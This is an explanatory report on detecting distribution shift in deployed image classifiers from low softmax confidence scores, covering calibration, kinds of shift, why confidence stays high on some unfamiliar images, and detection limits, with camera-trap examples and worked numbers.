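# Detecting distribution shift with low confidence scores from deployed image classifiers

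## What is a confidence score, and what is distribution shift?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as animal species or types of tissue. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on pictures that people have labelled. Along with its label, a classifier can output a confidence score, a number meant to express how likely the label is to be right. Distribution shift is a difference between the pictures a classifier receives in use and the pictures it was trained on. Confidence scores tend to drop on pictures that differ from the training pictures, and engineers use the drop as a warning.

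Operators need a warning of this kind because a deployed classifier usually receives images without their true labels. Ecologists, for example, leave motion-triggered cameras (camera traps) in woods and fields for months. One project in North Carolina collected 2.2 million wildlife images, 56% of them of white-tailed deer, and *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026) describes the effort of annotating so many deer by hand as a problem in itself. Even published evaluations sometimes lack manual labels. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a model for UK mammals, reports the model's confidence and how many images it flagged for review, but not its accuracy against manual labels. It also cautions that these results do not show that performance would carry over to a new site, camera or season.

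Suppose a classifier labels each picture from one woodland camera as deer, fox or badger. Nobody checks its labels, so nobody can compute its accuracy (the share of labels that are right). Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem for a classifier of cats and dogs in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*. They monitor the confidence scores instead, which are available for every image.

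### From logits to a confidence score

For each image the network computes one raw number per class, called a logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that are all positive and add up to 1. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier labels each image with the class that has the largest probability. That probability is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives it as the typical measure of a network's confidence. Below, "confidence" means the MSP unless another score is named.

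For a sharp daytime picture, the logits of deer, fox and badger might be 5, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. The probability of deer is 148.4/158.5, so the MSP is about 0.94. For a murkier picture, the logits might be 2, 1.5 and 1. The exponentials are then about 7.4, 4.5 and 2.7, which add up to 14.6, so the label is still "deer" but the MSP is about 0.51.

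Two properties of the formula matter for detection. First, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would leave every probability unchanged. Second, the probabilities must add up to 1 over the known classes, so the model cannot assign any probability to "none of these". The MSP of a three-class model therefore cannot go below one third, even for a picture of an empty field.

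### Calibration

An MSP of 0.94 looks like a 94% chance of being right, but nothing in the softmax formula guarantees that. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. As Guo and colleagues illustrate it, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(label is right | confidence = p) = p

A single prediction is either right or wrong, so calibration is a property of many predictions together, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) stresses in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

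Suppose the camera's owners test their classifier on 1,000 labelled images before they deploy it, and group the predictions by confidence:

| Confidence | Images | Correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |

This model is over-confident in every group. Its average confidence is 0.87 and its accuracy is 0.80. Researchers often summarise such a table with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by the number of images in each. Here it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.07. However, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer image models are under-confident on familiar data.

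Developers measure a classifier's calibration on labelled images from before deployment, and the classifier may not stay calibrated when the images change. If it did stay calibrated, its average confidence would match its accuracy, so developers could estimate accuracy without labels for the new images.

A score can be poorly calibrated and still help detect unusual images, because detection depends only on how the score ranks the images. Halving every maximum softmax probability (MSP), for example, would ruin calibration but leave the ranking unchanged. This is why Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, could propose the MSP as a simple baseline for telling familiar from unfamiliar images while warning against reading it as a true probability.

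### What can change after deployment

In the training data, an image x and its true label y follow some joint distribution p(x, y), which covers both what the images look like and how labels go with them. After deployment, images and their true labels follow a distribution q(x, y). Distribution shift means that q differs from p. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, point out that detecting, measuring and correcting a shift without labels from the new data requires an assumption about what p and q have in common. The usual categories of shift are assumptions of this kind.

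Under **covariate shift** the images change while the relation between image and label stays the same:

q(x, y) = q(x) p(y | x)

A deer photographed through a fogged lens looks blurred, but the correct label is still "deer". Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give another example of shift, in which a model trained on daytime images is used at night. A new camera can also cause a shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, lists lighting, colour, camera angle, background and vegetation among the things that vary between camera traps.

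Under **label shift** the class mix changes, while each class looks as it did before:

q(x, y) = q(y) p(x | y)

Under label shift, deer might rise from a third of the woodland pictures to nine in ten over a winter, while each deer still looks like those in the training set. Lipton and colleagues give an example with chest X-rays, in which a model trained when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia suddenly predicts it for 5% of them during an outbreak. They suspect the real rate is even higher, because a classifier trained when the disease was rare should be less likely to predict it in doubtful cases. Similarly, suppose a brown shape at dusk fits a deer and a fox equally well. If the two are equally common, the chance that it is a deer is 50%; if deer are nine times as common, it is 90%. Label shift therefore changes the correct label probabilities for an identical image, which by definition cannot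 happen under covariate shift.

A classifier has no labels for **new classes**. If an otter walks past the camera, the softmax function divides all the probability among deer, fox and badger. The picture is an out-of-distribution (OOD) image, which means it comes from a source other than the training distribution. Valdenegro-Toro distinguishes near OOD images, which resemble the training set and are easy to confuse with it, from far ones. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a fox would presumably be nearer than a house.

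Sources disagree on which type of shift includes new classes. Hodge and colleagues put them under label shift and Valdenegro-Toro under covariate shift, while *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a separate term, semantic shift. Lipton and colleagues define label shift more narrowly, as a change only in the proportions of classes already in the training data, and this definition is the clearest for this report.

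Concept shift is a change in what a label means, such as when biologists split one species into two. Confidence scores don't help detect it, because an unchanged classifier gives the same images the same scores, however many of its labels have become wrong.

Real shifts rarely fall into just one category. Koh and colleagues note that both the scenery and the frequencies of the animals vary between cameras. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* that seasons, weather and migration change both the background and the species mix even at a single fixed site.

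### Adversarial examples: a shift that someone has chosen

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed, usually slightly, to make a classifier give it a wrong label. The classifier might label a picture of a fox "deer" even though the picture looks unchanged to a person. To make an adversarial example, an attacker starts with an ordinary image, limits how much the pixel values may change, and searches within that limit for the change that most increases the classifier's loss, a number that measures how badly its output fits the true label.

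According to *A Research Agenda* (2019), developers assume that the images in use come from the same distribution as the training images, but the attacker supplies images from a different distribution, built to resemble the first closely. The altered fox is still a fox, so the relation between image and label stays the same. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) therefore treats the problem as classification under covariate shift.

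The comparison is limited because an attacker, unlike fog, can look for a new shift each time the defender retrains. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) also states that the common remedies for covariate shift do not work against adversarial images.

Detection faces a similar difficulty, which *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) explains. Most shift detectors first reduce an image to a few numbers, and many different images share the same numbers. A natural shift is unlikely to change the images without changing any of those numbers, but an attacker can deliberately search for a shift that does. The MSP is an extreme case because it reduces a whole image to one number. An attack designed with knowledge of the detector it must evade is called an adaptive attack.

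### Measuring a detector

The simplest detector flags every image whose confidence score falls below a chosen threshold. The scores below are invented, for five normal images from the woodland camera and four taken after its lens fogged up.

| Image | Source | MSP | Flagged at a threshold of 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | normal | 0.99 | no |
| B | normal | 0.97 | no |
| C | normal | 0.93 | no |
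| D | normal | 0.88 | no |
| E | normal | 0.62 | yes |
| F | shifted | 0.95 | no |
| G | shifted | 0.74 | yes |
| H | shifted | 0.58 | yes |
| I | shifted | 0.41 | yes |

The **detection rate** is the share of shifted images that the detector flags, here three out of four, or 75%. The **false-alarm rate** is the share of normal images that it flags, here one out of five, or 20%. Raising the threshold can increase both rates. Lowering it to 0.60 eliminates the false alarms but reduces the detection rate to 50%. The detector catches image F only if the threshold is above 0.95, and at 0.96 it also flags three of the five normal images.

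Comparing detectors at a single threshold can mislead, so researchers often report the **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a detector rates a random shifted image as more suspicious than a random normal one. For the MSP, more suspicious means lower confidence. The five normal and four shifted images in the table form 20 pairs. Image F has lower confidence than two of the normal images, G has lower confidence than four, and H and I have lower confidence than all five. The detector therefore orders 16 of the 20 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.80. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that the shifted images tend to have higher confidence than the normal ones.

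A detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If 100 of 10,000 images are shifted, the threshold of 0.80 would flag about 75 of them and about 1,980 normal images, so fewer than one in 25 flags would be correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC is not ideal when one group is far more common than the other.

Papers also differ on which group they call positive. If normal images are the positive class, a true positive rate of 95% means a false-alarm rate of 5%, and a false positive rate of 30% means that the detector missed 30% of the shifted images, a detection rate of 70%. The AUROC is the same under both conventions if the scores are reversed along with the labels.

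### Three questions to ask of confidence

Operators use confidence scores to judge whether an image is unfamiliar, whether the stream of images has changed, and whether accuracy has fallen. These can differ. One otter among 5,000 deer and foxes is an unfamiliar image, but it barely alters the stream and adds only one error. If deer become more common over the winter, the stream changes even though no single image is unusual. Detecting that change requires a batch test, which judges many images together, so its detection and false-alarm rates are calculated over batches instead of images.

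A changed stream is not necessarily a problem. If the classifier is better at recognizing deer than foxes, a winter with a larger share of deer will raise its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues observe that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. A shift is harmful if it lowers accuracy by more than the operator tolerates. If the operator tolerates a loss of five percentage points, a fall from 92% to 80% is harmful, but a fall to 90% is not. Without labels, the operator cannot compute the new accuracy and has to estimate it, and every such estimate depends on an assumption about how the images have changed.

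## Why does confidence fall on unfamiliar images, and when does it stay high?

An image classifier computes its logits in two stages. Most of its layers turn the picture into a list of numbers called features, each of which responds to some visual pattern. The last layer multiplies every feature by a weight for each class and adds up the products. If h is the list of features, w_k the list of weights for class k and b_k a constant called the bias, then

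logit of class k = w_k · h + b_k

Training adjusts features and weights together, so the network learns features for the patterns that separate its own classes. An unfamiliar image tends to contain few of those patterns, or odd combinations of them. The table below shows the effect with invented numbers for the deer, fox and badger classifier. Its three features stand for slender legs (a sign of deer), a bushy tail (fox) and a striped head (badger). Each feature adds its full value to the logit of its own class and subtracts half its value from each of the other two logits. The biases are zero.

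| Picture | Legs | Tail | Stripes | Logits (deer, fox, badger) | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3.5, −1.0, −2.5 | 0.99 |
| Otter | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4, 0.1, −0.5 | 0.47 |
| Pony | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.0, 2.0, −4.0 | 0.50 |
| Dog | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | −1.75, 3.5, −1.75 | 0.99 |

The otter activates all three features weakly, so its logits lie within 0.9 of each other and the softmax function spreads the probability fairly evenly. The pony activates two features strongly, but they support different classes, so those classes tie. The dog is just as unfamiliar, but it has a tail like a fox's and no features that count against the fox label, so it gets the same confidence score as the real deer.

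Confidence falls on the otter because familiar patterns are missing, not because any step of this calculation measures novelty. Those patterns can be missing for other reasons, so a deer half hidden behind a tree should also get a lower score. Conversely, an otter standing next to a deer may not lower the score at all, because the deer still provides all the patterns that produce a high deer logit.

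### Evidence from trained networks

Confidence often falls only modestly on unfamiliar images. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained classifiers on four collections of small images and recorded each classifier's average confidence on images from outside its training collection. The four collections included CIFAR-10, which has photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and CIFAR-100, which has photographs of 100 kinds of object.

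| Training images | Own test images | Unfamiliar images | Smoothed random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | letters 0.82, clothing 0.65 | 0.46 |
| House numbers | 0.98 | CIFAR-10 0.73 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | house numbers 0.80, CIFAR-100 0.76 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | house numbers 0.57, CIFAR-10 0.56 | 0.61 |

A ten-class network that spread its probability evenly across the classes would have a confidence of 0.10. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.80 on house numbers, and it was more confident on noise than on any of the unfamiliar photographs. The network trained on digits was more confident on letters, which share strokes with digits, than on clothing. All of these networks were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces over-confidence, so networks trained without it might be more confident.

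Other researchers have looked inside the network for the cause. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, rewrite each logit (leaving out the bias) as a product of two lengths and an angle:

w_k · h = |w_k| × |h| × cos θ_k

|h| measures how strongly the features respond overall, and θ_k is the angle between the features and the weights of class k, which is small when the features form the pattern typical of that class. If |h| shrinks, all the logits shrink in proportion and the softmax flattens. For example, if the deer's features were a quarter as strong as those in the table, its confidence would be 0.65 instead of 0.99. In networks trained on several image collections, Pearce and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tended to have both weaker features and a poorer match to every class. The otter has weak features, and the pony matches every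 class poorly.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) traced how the signal weakens through a network's layers. The signal shrank more in the later layers as images became stranger, both in a small network shown rotated digits and in a larger one shown noisy CIFAR-10 images. Each layer's weights respond mainly to a limited set of directions in the incoming features, and less of a strange image lay along those directions. As the signal fades, the biases contribute a larger share of the output. The researchers also calculated what a late layer would produce if its input were zero, and the result was close to the best constant guess, which for an ordinary classifier is the mix of classes in the training data.

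Kang and colleagues also tested the prediction on eight datasets, which included corrupted photographs and sketches. They measured how unusual each test set was by training a simple model to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the classifier's predictions came to the constant guess. The pattern had exceptions, including adversarial examples, and they say they cannot yet specify when it will hold.

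By this account, a classifier trained with unbalanced classes could revert to its constant guess on an unfamiliar image and still appear confident. If three classes each supply a third of the training images, the constant guess has a confidence of one third. If 90% of the images show deer, the constant guess is "deer" with a confidence of 0.90.

Weak features alone may not be enough to lower confidence. Pearce and colleagues argue that the arrangement of the class weights matters too. Training tends to give the classes weight vectors of similar length that point in evenly spread directions, with small biases. The researchers tested the effect of this arrangement by fixing the last layer's weights in various patterns and training the rest of a small network to recognise three digits. Every version reached about 99.5% accuracy on digits, but only the evenly spread arrangement and the one learned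 in training separated digits well from pictures of clothing. This is good evidence that accuracy on familiar images does not guarantee a useful fall in confidence on unfamiliar ones, although it comes from a single small network and an easy task.

### Scaling an image up: the ReLU theorem

Hein and colleagues proved that for a large family of networks, confidence approaches its maximum far from the training data. The family consists of networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take almost any input x and multiply all its values by a growing number a. The theorem states that some class k then satisfies

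p_k(ax) → 1 as a → ∞

The proof relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. The network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions. Within each region, the same units stay active, so every logit is a fixed weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, with weights specific to that region. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot re-enter it. As *a* grows, the input moves along a straight line, so it must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the class with the highest rate gains an ever-larger lead over the others, without limit.

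Suppose the two logits of a two-class network in the last region are 0.3a and 0.1a. The gap between them is 0.2a, and the confidence is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.2a))

| a | Logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 3 and 1 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 15 and 5 | above 0.999 |

Biases do not prevent this. Adding 1 to the second logit makes the second class win until a = 5, but the first class then overtakes it and has a confidence above 0.999 by a = 50. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides all logits by a fixed number, does not prevent it either. If that number is 2, the confidence at a = 100 is what it would otherwise have been at a = 50.

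The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weighted sums (apart from the constants) in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition, since it is hard to imagine an ordinary trained network violating it. High confidence far from the training data comes from the ReLU network rather than the softmax function, because they proved the opposite result for radial basis function networks, whose units respond to how close an input is to stored training examples. Far from all the examples, every unit's output approaches zero, so the logits become equal and the confidence approaches 1/K for K classes.

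#### What bounded pixel values change

Photographs cannot be scaled up indefinitely, because each pixel value has a maximum. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an image whose brightest value is 0.5 can at most be doubled. In the two-logit example, doubling raises the confidence from 0.55 to just 0.60. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the theorem does not directly apply to images.

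Pixel values are limited, so the proof does not apply to valid images, but a network can still have high confidence on them. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until their CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then reduced every value above 1 to 1, which made the result a valid image again. The network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of these images. At a factor of 8.1, this reduction would set about 88% of the values to the maximum and leave a nearly white picture with darker specks, a kind of image that a woodland camera would rarely take.

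The theorem also does not contradict the findings of Kang and colleagues. They studied real images with a limited range of values, and their mathematical analysis covers only inputs up to a fixed magnitude, whereas Hein and colleagues let the magnitude grow without limit. A network can therefore lose confidence on a sketch or a blurred photograph but gain it on an input 50 times too bright.

### Familiar features in unfamiliar images

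When a classifier gives an ordinary unfamiliar photograph high confidence, the usual reason is that the photograph's final-layer features fall in the same range as those of familiar images, as happened with the dog in the first table. Pearce and colleagues compared the possible causes on standard image collections and found that this overlap contributed more than extrapolation of the kind in the ReLU theorem. The softmax cannot separate two images with the same features, however different they look to a person.

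A new class may not lower confidence if it resembles a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new categories so similar to the training categories that a classifier mistakes one for the other with high confidence.

### Domain feature collapse

Confidence scores can also overlap between images that look nothing alike. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studied networks trained on a single domain, meaning one kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. For a network trained on colon tissue slides, a confidence threshold low enough to spare most slides missed many images of digits, street scenes and everyday objects. A threshold that detected 95% of these images also flagged 53% of the normal slides.

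One explanation is that training favors features that help the network tell classes apart. If every training picture comes from one woodland camera, they all contain trees. Trees don't help to tell a fox from a badger, so a feature for them would not improve the network's training performance. When the network is later given a picture of a car park, its features don't show that the trees are missing.

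To turn this into a theorem, Yang and colleagues divide an image into domain features x_d, which are the same in kind throughout the training set, and class features x_y, which determine the label within it. They use mutual information, written I(A; B), which is zero exactly when A and B are statistically independent. They then treat training as a search for features h that minimise

I(x; h) − β I(h; y)

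The first term penalises the network for keeping information about the image, and the second rewards it for keeping information about the label y. Keeping information about x_d increases the penalty but not the reward, so the best features h discard all of it, giving I(x_d; h) = 0.

The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. One is that x_d and x_y are independent. If foxes visit the camera mainly at night, when it takes grey infrared pictures, greyness helps to predict the label, so training favours keeping it. Another is that training removes all information that isn't needed to predict the label. Ordinary training minimises classification errors and has no explicit penalty on I(x; h). Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice, and that their experiments do not show that the mutual information is zero.

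Another problem is that mutual information is an average over a particular set of images, here the training domain. A network could ignore every variation in x_d among woodland pictures and still respond to a car park, because nothing in training determined how it should treat car parks.

The same paper contains results that test the claim of complete loss. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from the typical features of the nearest class, taking into account how much they normally vary. If the network had discarded all domain information, this score would do no better than confidence. In fact it did far better with the same trained networks:

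| Training images | False-alarm rate, MSP | False-alarm rate, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 53.0% | 12.5% |
| Kidney tissue | 76.6% | 3.8% |

*(Both at a 95% detection rate for images from other domains.)*

Much of the information was evidently still in the network, but the MSP did not use it. Performance also depended on the type of unfamiliar image. For the colon network, separating tissue slides from other images by confidence gave a false alarm rate of only 3.3% for chest X-rays but 96.1% for pictures of textures. Textures probably happen to activate the features for tissue types while X-rays do not, since a general loss of domain information would not explain such a difference.

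Even so, there is good evidence that narrow training makes images from other domains harder to detect. Yang and colleagues tested DINOv2, which Meta trained on a wide variety of unlabelled images, before and after further training on each single domain. They scored each image by the distance from its features to the nearest training features. Averaged over ten datasets, the false-alarm rate for images from other domains rose from 0.9% to 25.4% after the further training. The network design and type of score were the same in both cases, so the narrow training is the likely cause.

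The group has since made a weaker and more plausible claim. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue that a single-domain network becomes insensitive to changes of domain but may still retain some trace of them. Its features vary mainly along the few directions that separate the classes, and its last layer ignores most other directions. Confidence therefore does not fall if an unfamiliar image resembles the training images along the class directions. This condition fits the contrast between textures and X-rays.

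Measurements of the features support much of this. In six of eight datasets, the features effectively used about as many directions as there were classes. Unfamiliar images still left more signal than normal ones in the remaining directions, in 28 of 30 training runs on those six datasets and in all ten runs on the other two. Those two contained photographs of rocks and of household waste, and their features used many more directions than there were classes, so the theory predicts only mild insensitivity for them. In the 2025 experiments, however, confidence did worse for the rock network, with a false-alarm rate of 71.8%, than for the colon network, with 53.0%. Collapse therefore cannot be the only reason for failure. The rock collection also has only about 1,550 training images, which may have left the network with poor features.

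### How calibration decays under shift

Even when confidence falls, it may fall by less than accuracy. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) reports that Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse under distribution shift even where a model keeps part of its accuracy. It also summarises later work by Wiles and colleagues, which found that larger models and larger pretraining datasets tend to improve both accuracy and calibration on shifted images. Calibration error is usually small on familiar images. Dogah trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 and measured expected calibration errors of 0.034 to 0.043 before any correction.

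Image noise can make the gap between confidence and accuracy much larger. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 networks on 19 artificial corruptions, each at five severity levels. Under the four types of noise, confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38 on average. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a network they tested had an average confidence of 0.963 and an accuracy of 0.921, a gap of about 0.04.

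Noise inflated confidence more than blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, or digital corruptions such as compression did. The size of the difference can only be judged indirectly, from a second score that Kalita and Singh tested. This score checks whether a prediction stays the same under six mild changes to the image, including a slight rotation and blur. The more over-confident the networks were under a corruption, the more information this check added to confidence (the rank correlation was 0.88). The check separated right from wrong predictions better than the gap between the two largest logits did under noise, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. It was worse by about 0.04 under blur, and level or worse under weather effects. This suggests that confidence is considerably more trustworthy under blur and bad weather than under noise.

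The mechanism described above may explain this. Blur weakens the features and flattens the softmax by removing detail, while noise adds detail, some of which may resemble patterns the network learned to detect. Consistent with this, blurring, which removes part of the noise, was the most useful of the six changes on noisy images. If the prediction changed after blurring, the noise had probably produced the original prediction.

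Calibration can also suffer when only the class mix changes. Kalita and Singh trained seven networks on retinal scans from four classes. In the training set, 47% of scans were normal and 8% showed drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, while in the test set all four classes were equally common. The expected calibration error was between 0.115 and 0.167, compared with 0.008 to 0.018 for the same seven designs on CIFAR-10. The scans were also harder to classify, so the new mix does not explain the whole difference, but it did have a large effect on the predictions. In 33 training runs on the same scans, covering four of the seven designs, adjusting the logits for the true test mix raised the average share of drusen scans that the networks recognised from 14% to 53%.

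A low score alone doesn't prove shift either. Kalita and Singh deliberately trained one network for only 50 steps, and it classified 79% of clean images correctly with an average confidence of 0.26. It is more useful to compare a network's confidence on new images with its confidence on normal ones.

Average confidence can fall while over-confidence grows, so the over-confidence of 0.38 under noise is compatible with the finding of Kang and colleagues that noisier images push predictions towards the constant guess. Suppose noise lowers a network's accuracy from 0.92 to 0.45 and its average confidence from 0.96 to 0.83. Over-confidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, then grows from 0.04 to 0.38. An operator who watched only for a drop in confidence would notice that something had changed, but one who used the drop to estimate lost accuracy would get 13 percentage points instead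 of 47.

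## How well does low confidence flag a single unfamiliar image?

To set up the simplest confidence monitor, an operator runs the classifier on a collection of normal images and records the MSP of each. The operator then chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate and sets the threshold so that this share of the normal images scores below it. The monitor flags every new image that scores below the threshold. With 1,000 normal images and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold would be just above the 50th-lowest score.

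The procedure requires normal images that the network has not trained on, but no true labels or examples of unfamiliar images. Networks tend to be more confident on their training images, so a threshold based on those would be too high. The threshold is also only an estimate. If an operator uses 1,000 images to set it for a 5% false-alarm rate, the actual rate on later normal images will usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%.

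The chest X-ray classifier in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* has a monitor of this kind, meant to catch mistakes such as an uploaded X-ray of a limb. The classifier estimates the probability of each label separately rather than with a softmax, but the monitor still flags an image if the largest probability is below a threshold.

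### Early results on small images

Hendrycks and Gimpel, who proposed the MSP as a baseline in 2016, trained networks on three small-image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured how well the MSP distinguished each network's own test images from other kinds of images.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Average MSP on the unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
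| CIFAR-10 | scene photographs | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | random noise | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | scene photographs | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | random noise | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| MNIST | handwritten characters | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| MNIST | typeface letters | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | greyscale photographs | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| MNIST | random noise | 0.90 | 0.91 |

*(The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each pixel value comes from a bell curve.)*

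The digit network had an average confidence of 0.91 on noise. If confidence were the probability of being correct, about nine in ten of its labels would be right, but no digit is a correct label for noise. The softmax easily produces values this high because it uses exponentials. With ten classes, the MSP is 0.91 when the largest logit is 4.5 above the other nine and those nine are equal.

Noise images still had a lower MSP than real digits 90% of the time, because the real digits scored even higher. Hein and colleagues measured an average MSP of 0.99 for their own digit network on its test images. On such a network, a threshold of 0.97 would flag a noise image that scored 0.91.

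A confidence score that is unusually low for one network can be normal for another. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks both had an average confidence of 0.77 on noise, but the AUROC was 0.97 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.88 for the CIFAR-100 network. This is probably because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so a network trained on it is less confident on its normal images and a score of 0.77 stands out less. An operator therefore cannot copy a threshold from one classifier to another.

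Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the MSP to find mistakes on familiar images. It separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. Some false alarms are still worth checking because the classifier has mislabelled a familiar image. However, a low score does not show whether an image is unfamiliar or merely difficult.

### Larger photographs and unseen animals

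The high AUROCs came from tests on small images, where most of the unfamiliar images looked very different from the training set. *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2019) reports a harder test on five publicly available networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It compares the networks' confidence on 100,000 ImageNet test images with their confidence on 7,913 photographs of ten kinds of animal that are not among the ImageNet categories, and on 3,456 video frames, which have flaws such as motion blur.

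| Network | Error rate on ImageNet | AUROC, unseen animals | AUROC, video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet25 | 48.4% | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| SqueezeNet | 45.6% | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| VGG19 | 28.7% | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| ResNet50 | 25.1% | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| NASNetAlarge | 17.5% | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Four of the five networks did little better than chance at flagging the unseen animals by low confidence. NASNetAlarge made the fewest errors on ImageNet, but its confidence scores flagged video frames no better than those of MobileNet25, which mislabelled almost half of its test images.

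The results also varied between animals. The networks were much less confident on bats than on normal images, but their confidence on blue whales was much closer to normal. They were more confident on bobcats than on normal images. ImageNet has a category for lynxes, which look very similar, so bobcats probably activate the lynx features strongly.

This variation matters to an operator who plans to look only at the most suspicious images. Sun and Lampert (2018), in an earlier version of *KS(conf)*, mixed unseen animals with ImageNet images and picked out the ten images with the lowest confidence. This worked very well for bats, but for blue whales and bobcats it found fewer of the unseen animals than picking ten images at random would have. In the same experiments, NASNetAlarge labelled every image of random black and white pixels "window screen", with higher confidence overall than it had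 on undamaged photographs.

### The total variation limit

A different threshold could not have made these detectors reliable. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of values. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For two histograms, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding bars. The figures below are invented.

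| MSP | Normal images | Unfamiliar images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| above 0.9 | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

The differences add up to 40 points, and TV is half of that, or 0.20. A detector that flags every image with confidence up to 0.9 catches 50% of the unfamiliar images and 30% of the normal ones, a gap of 20 points. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches 15% of the unfamiliar images and 5% of the normal ones, a gap of 10 points.

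No rule based on these bands can achieve a gap of more than 20 points. Any such rule amounts to choosing a set of scores to flag. The detection rate is the share of unfamiliar images with scores in that set, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal images with scores in it. By the definition of TV,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV

This holds even for unusual rules, such as flagging only scores between 0.5 and 0.9.

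The inequality also limits the AUROC. At a false-alarm rate of f, the detection rate can be at most f + TV, and never more than 1. The area under that ceiling is

AUROC ≤ (1 + 2TV − TV²) / 2

With a TV of 0.2, the ceiling starts at a detection rate of 0.2, rises to 1 at a false-alarm rate of 0.8 and stays there. The area under the sloping part is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the area under the flat part is 0.2, for a total of 0.68.

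For the unseen animals, Sun and Lampert estimated a total variation distance (TV) below 0.2 for all five networks. An operator who accepted a 5% false-alarm rate could therefore catch at most 25% of these images. Catching 95% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.90. These estimates pool all ten kinds of animal, so the limit on detection for bats alone would be higher.

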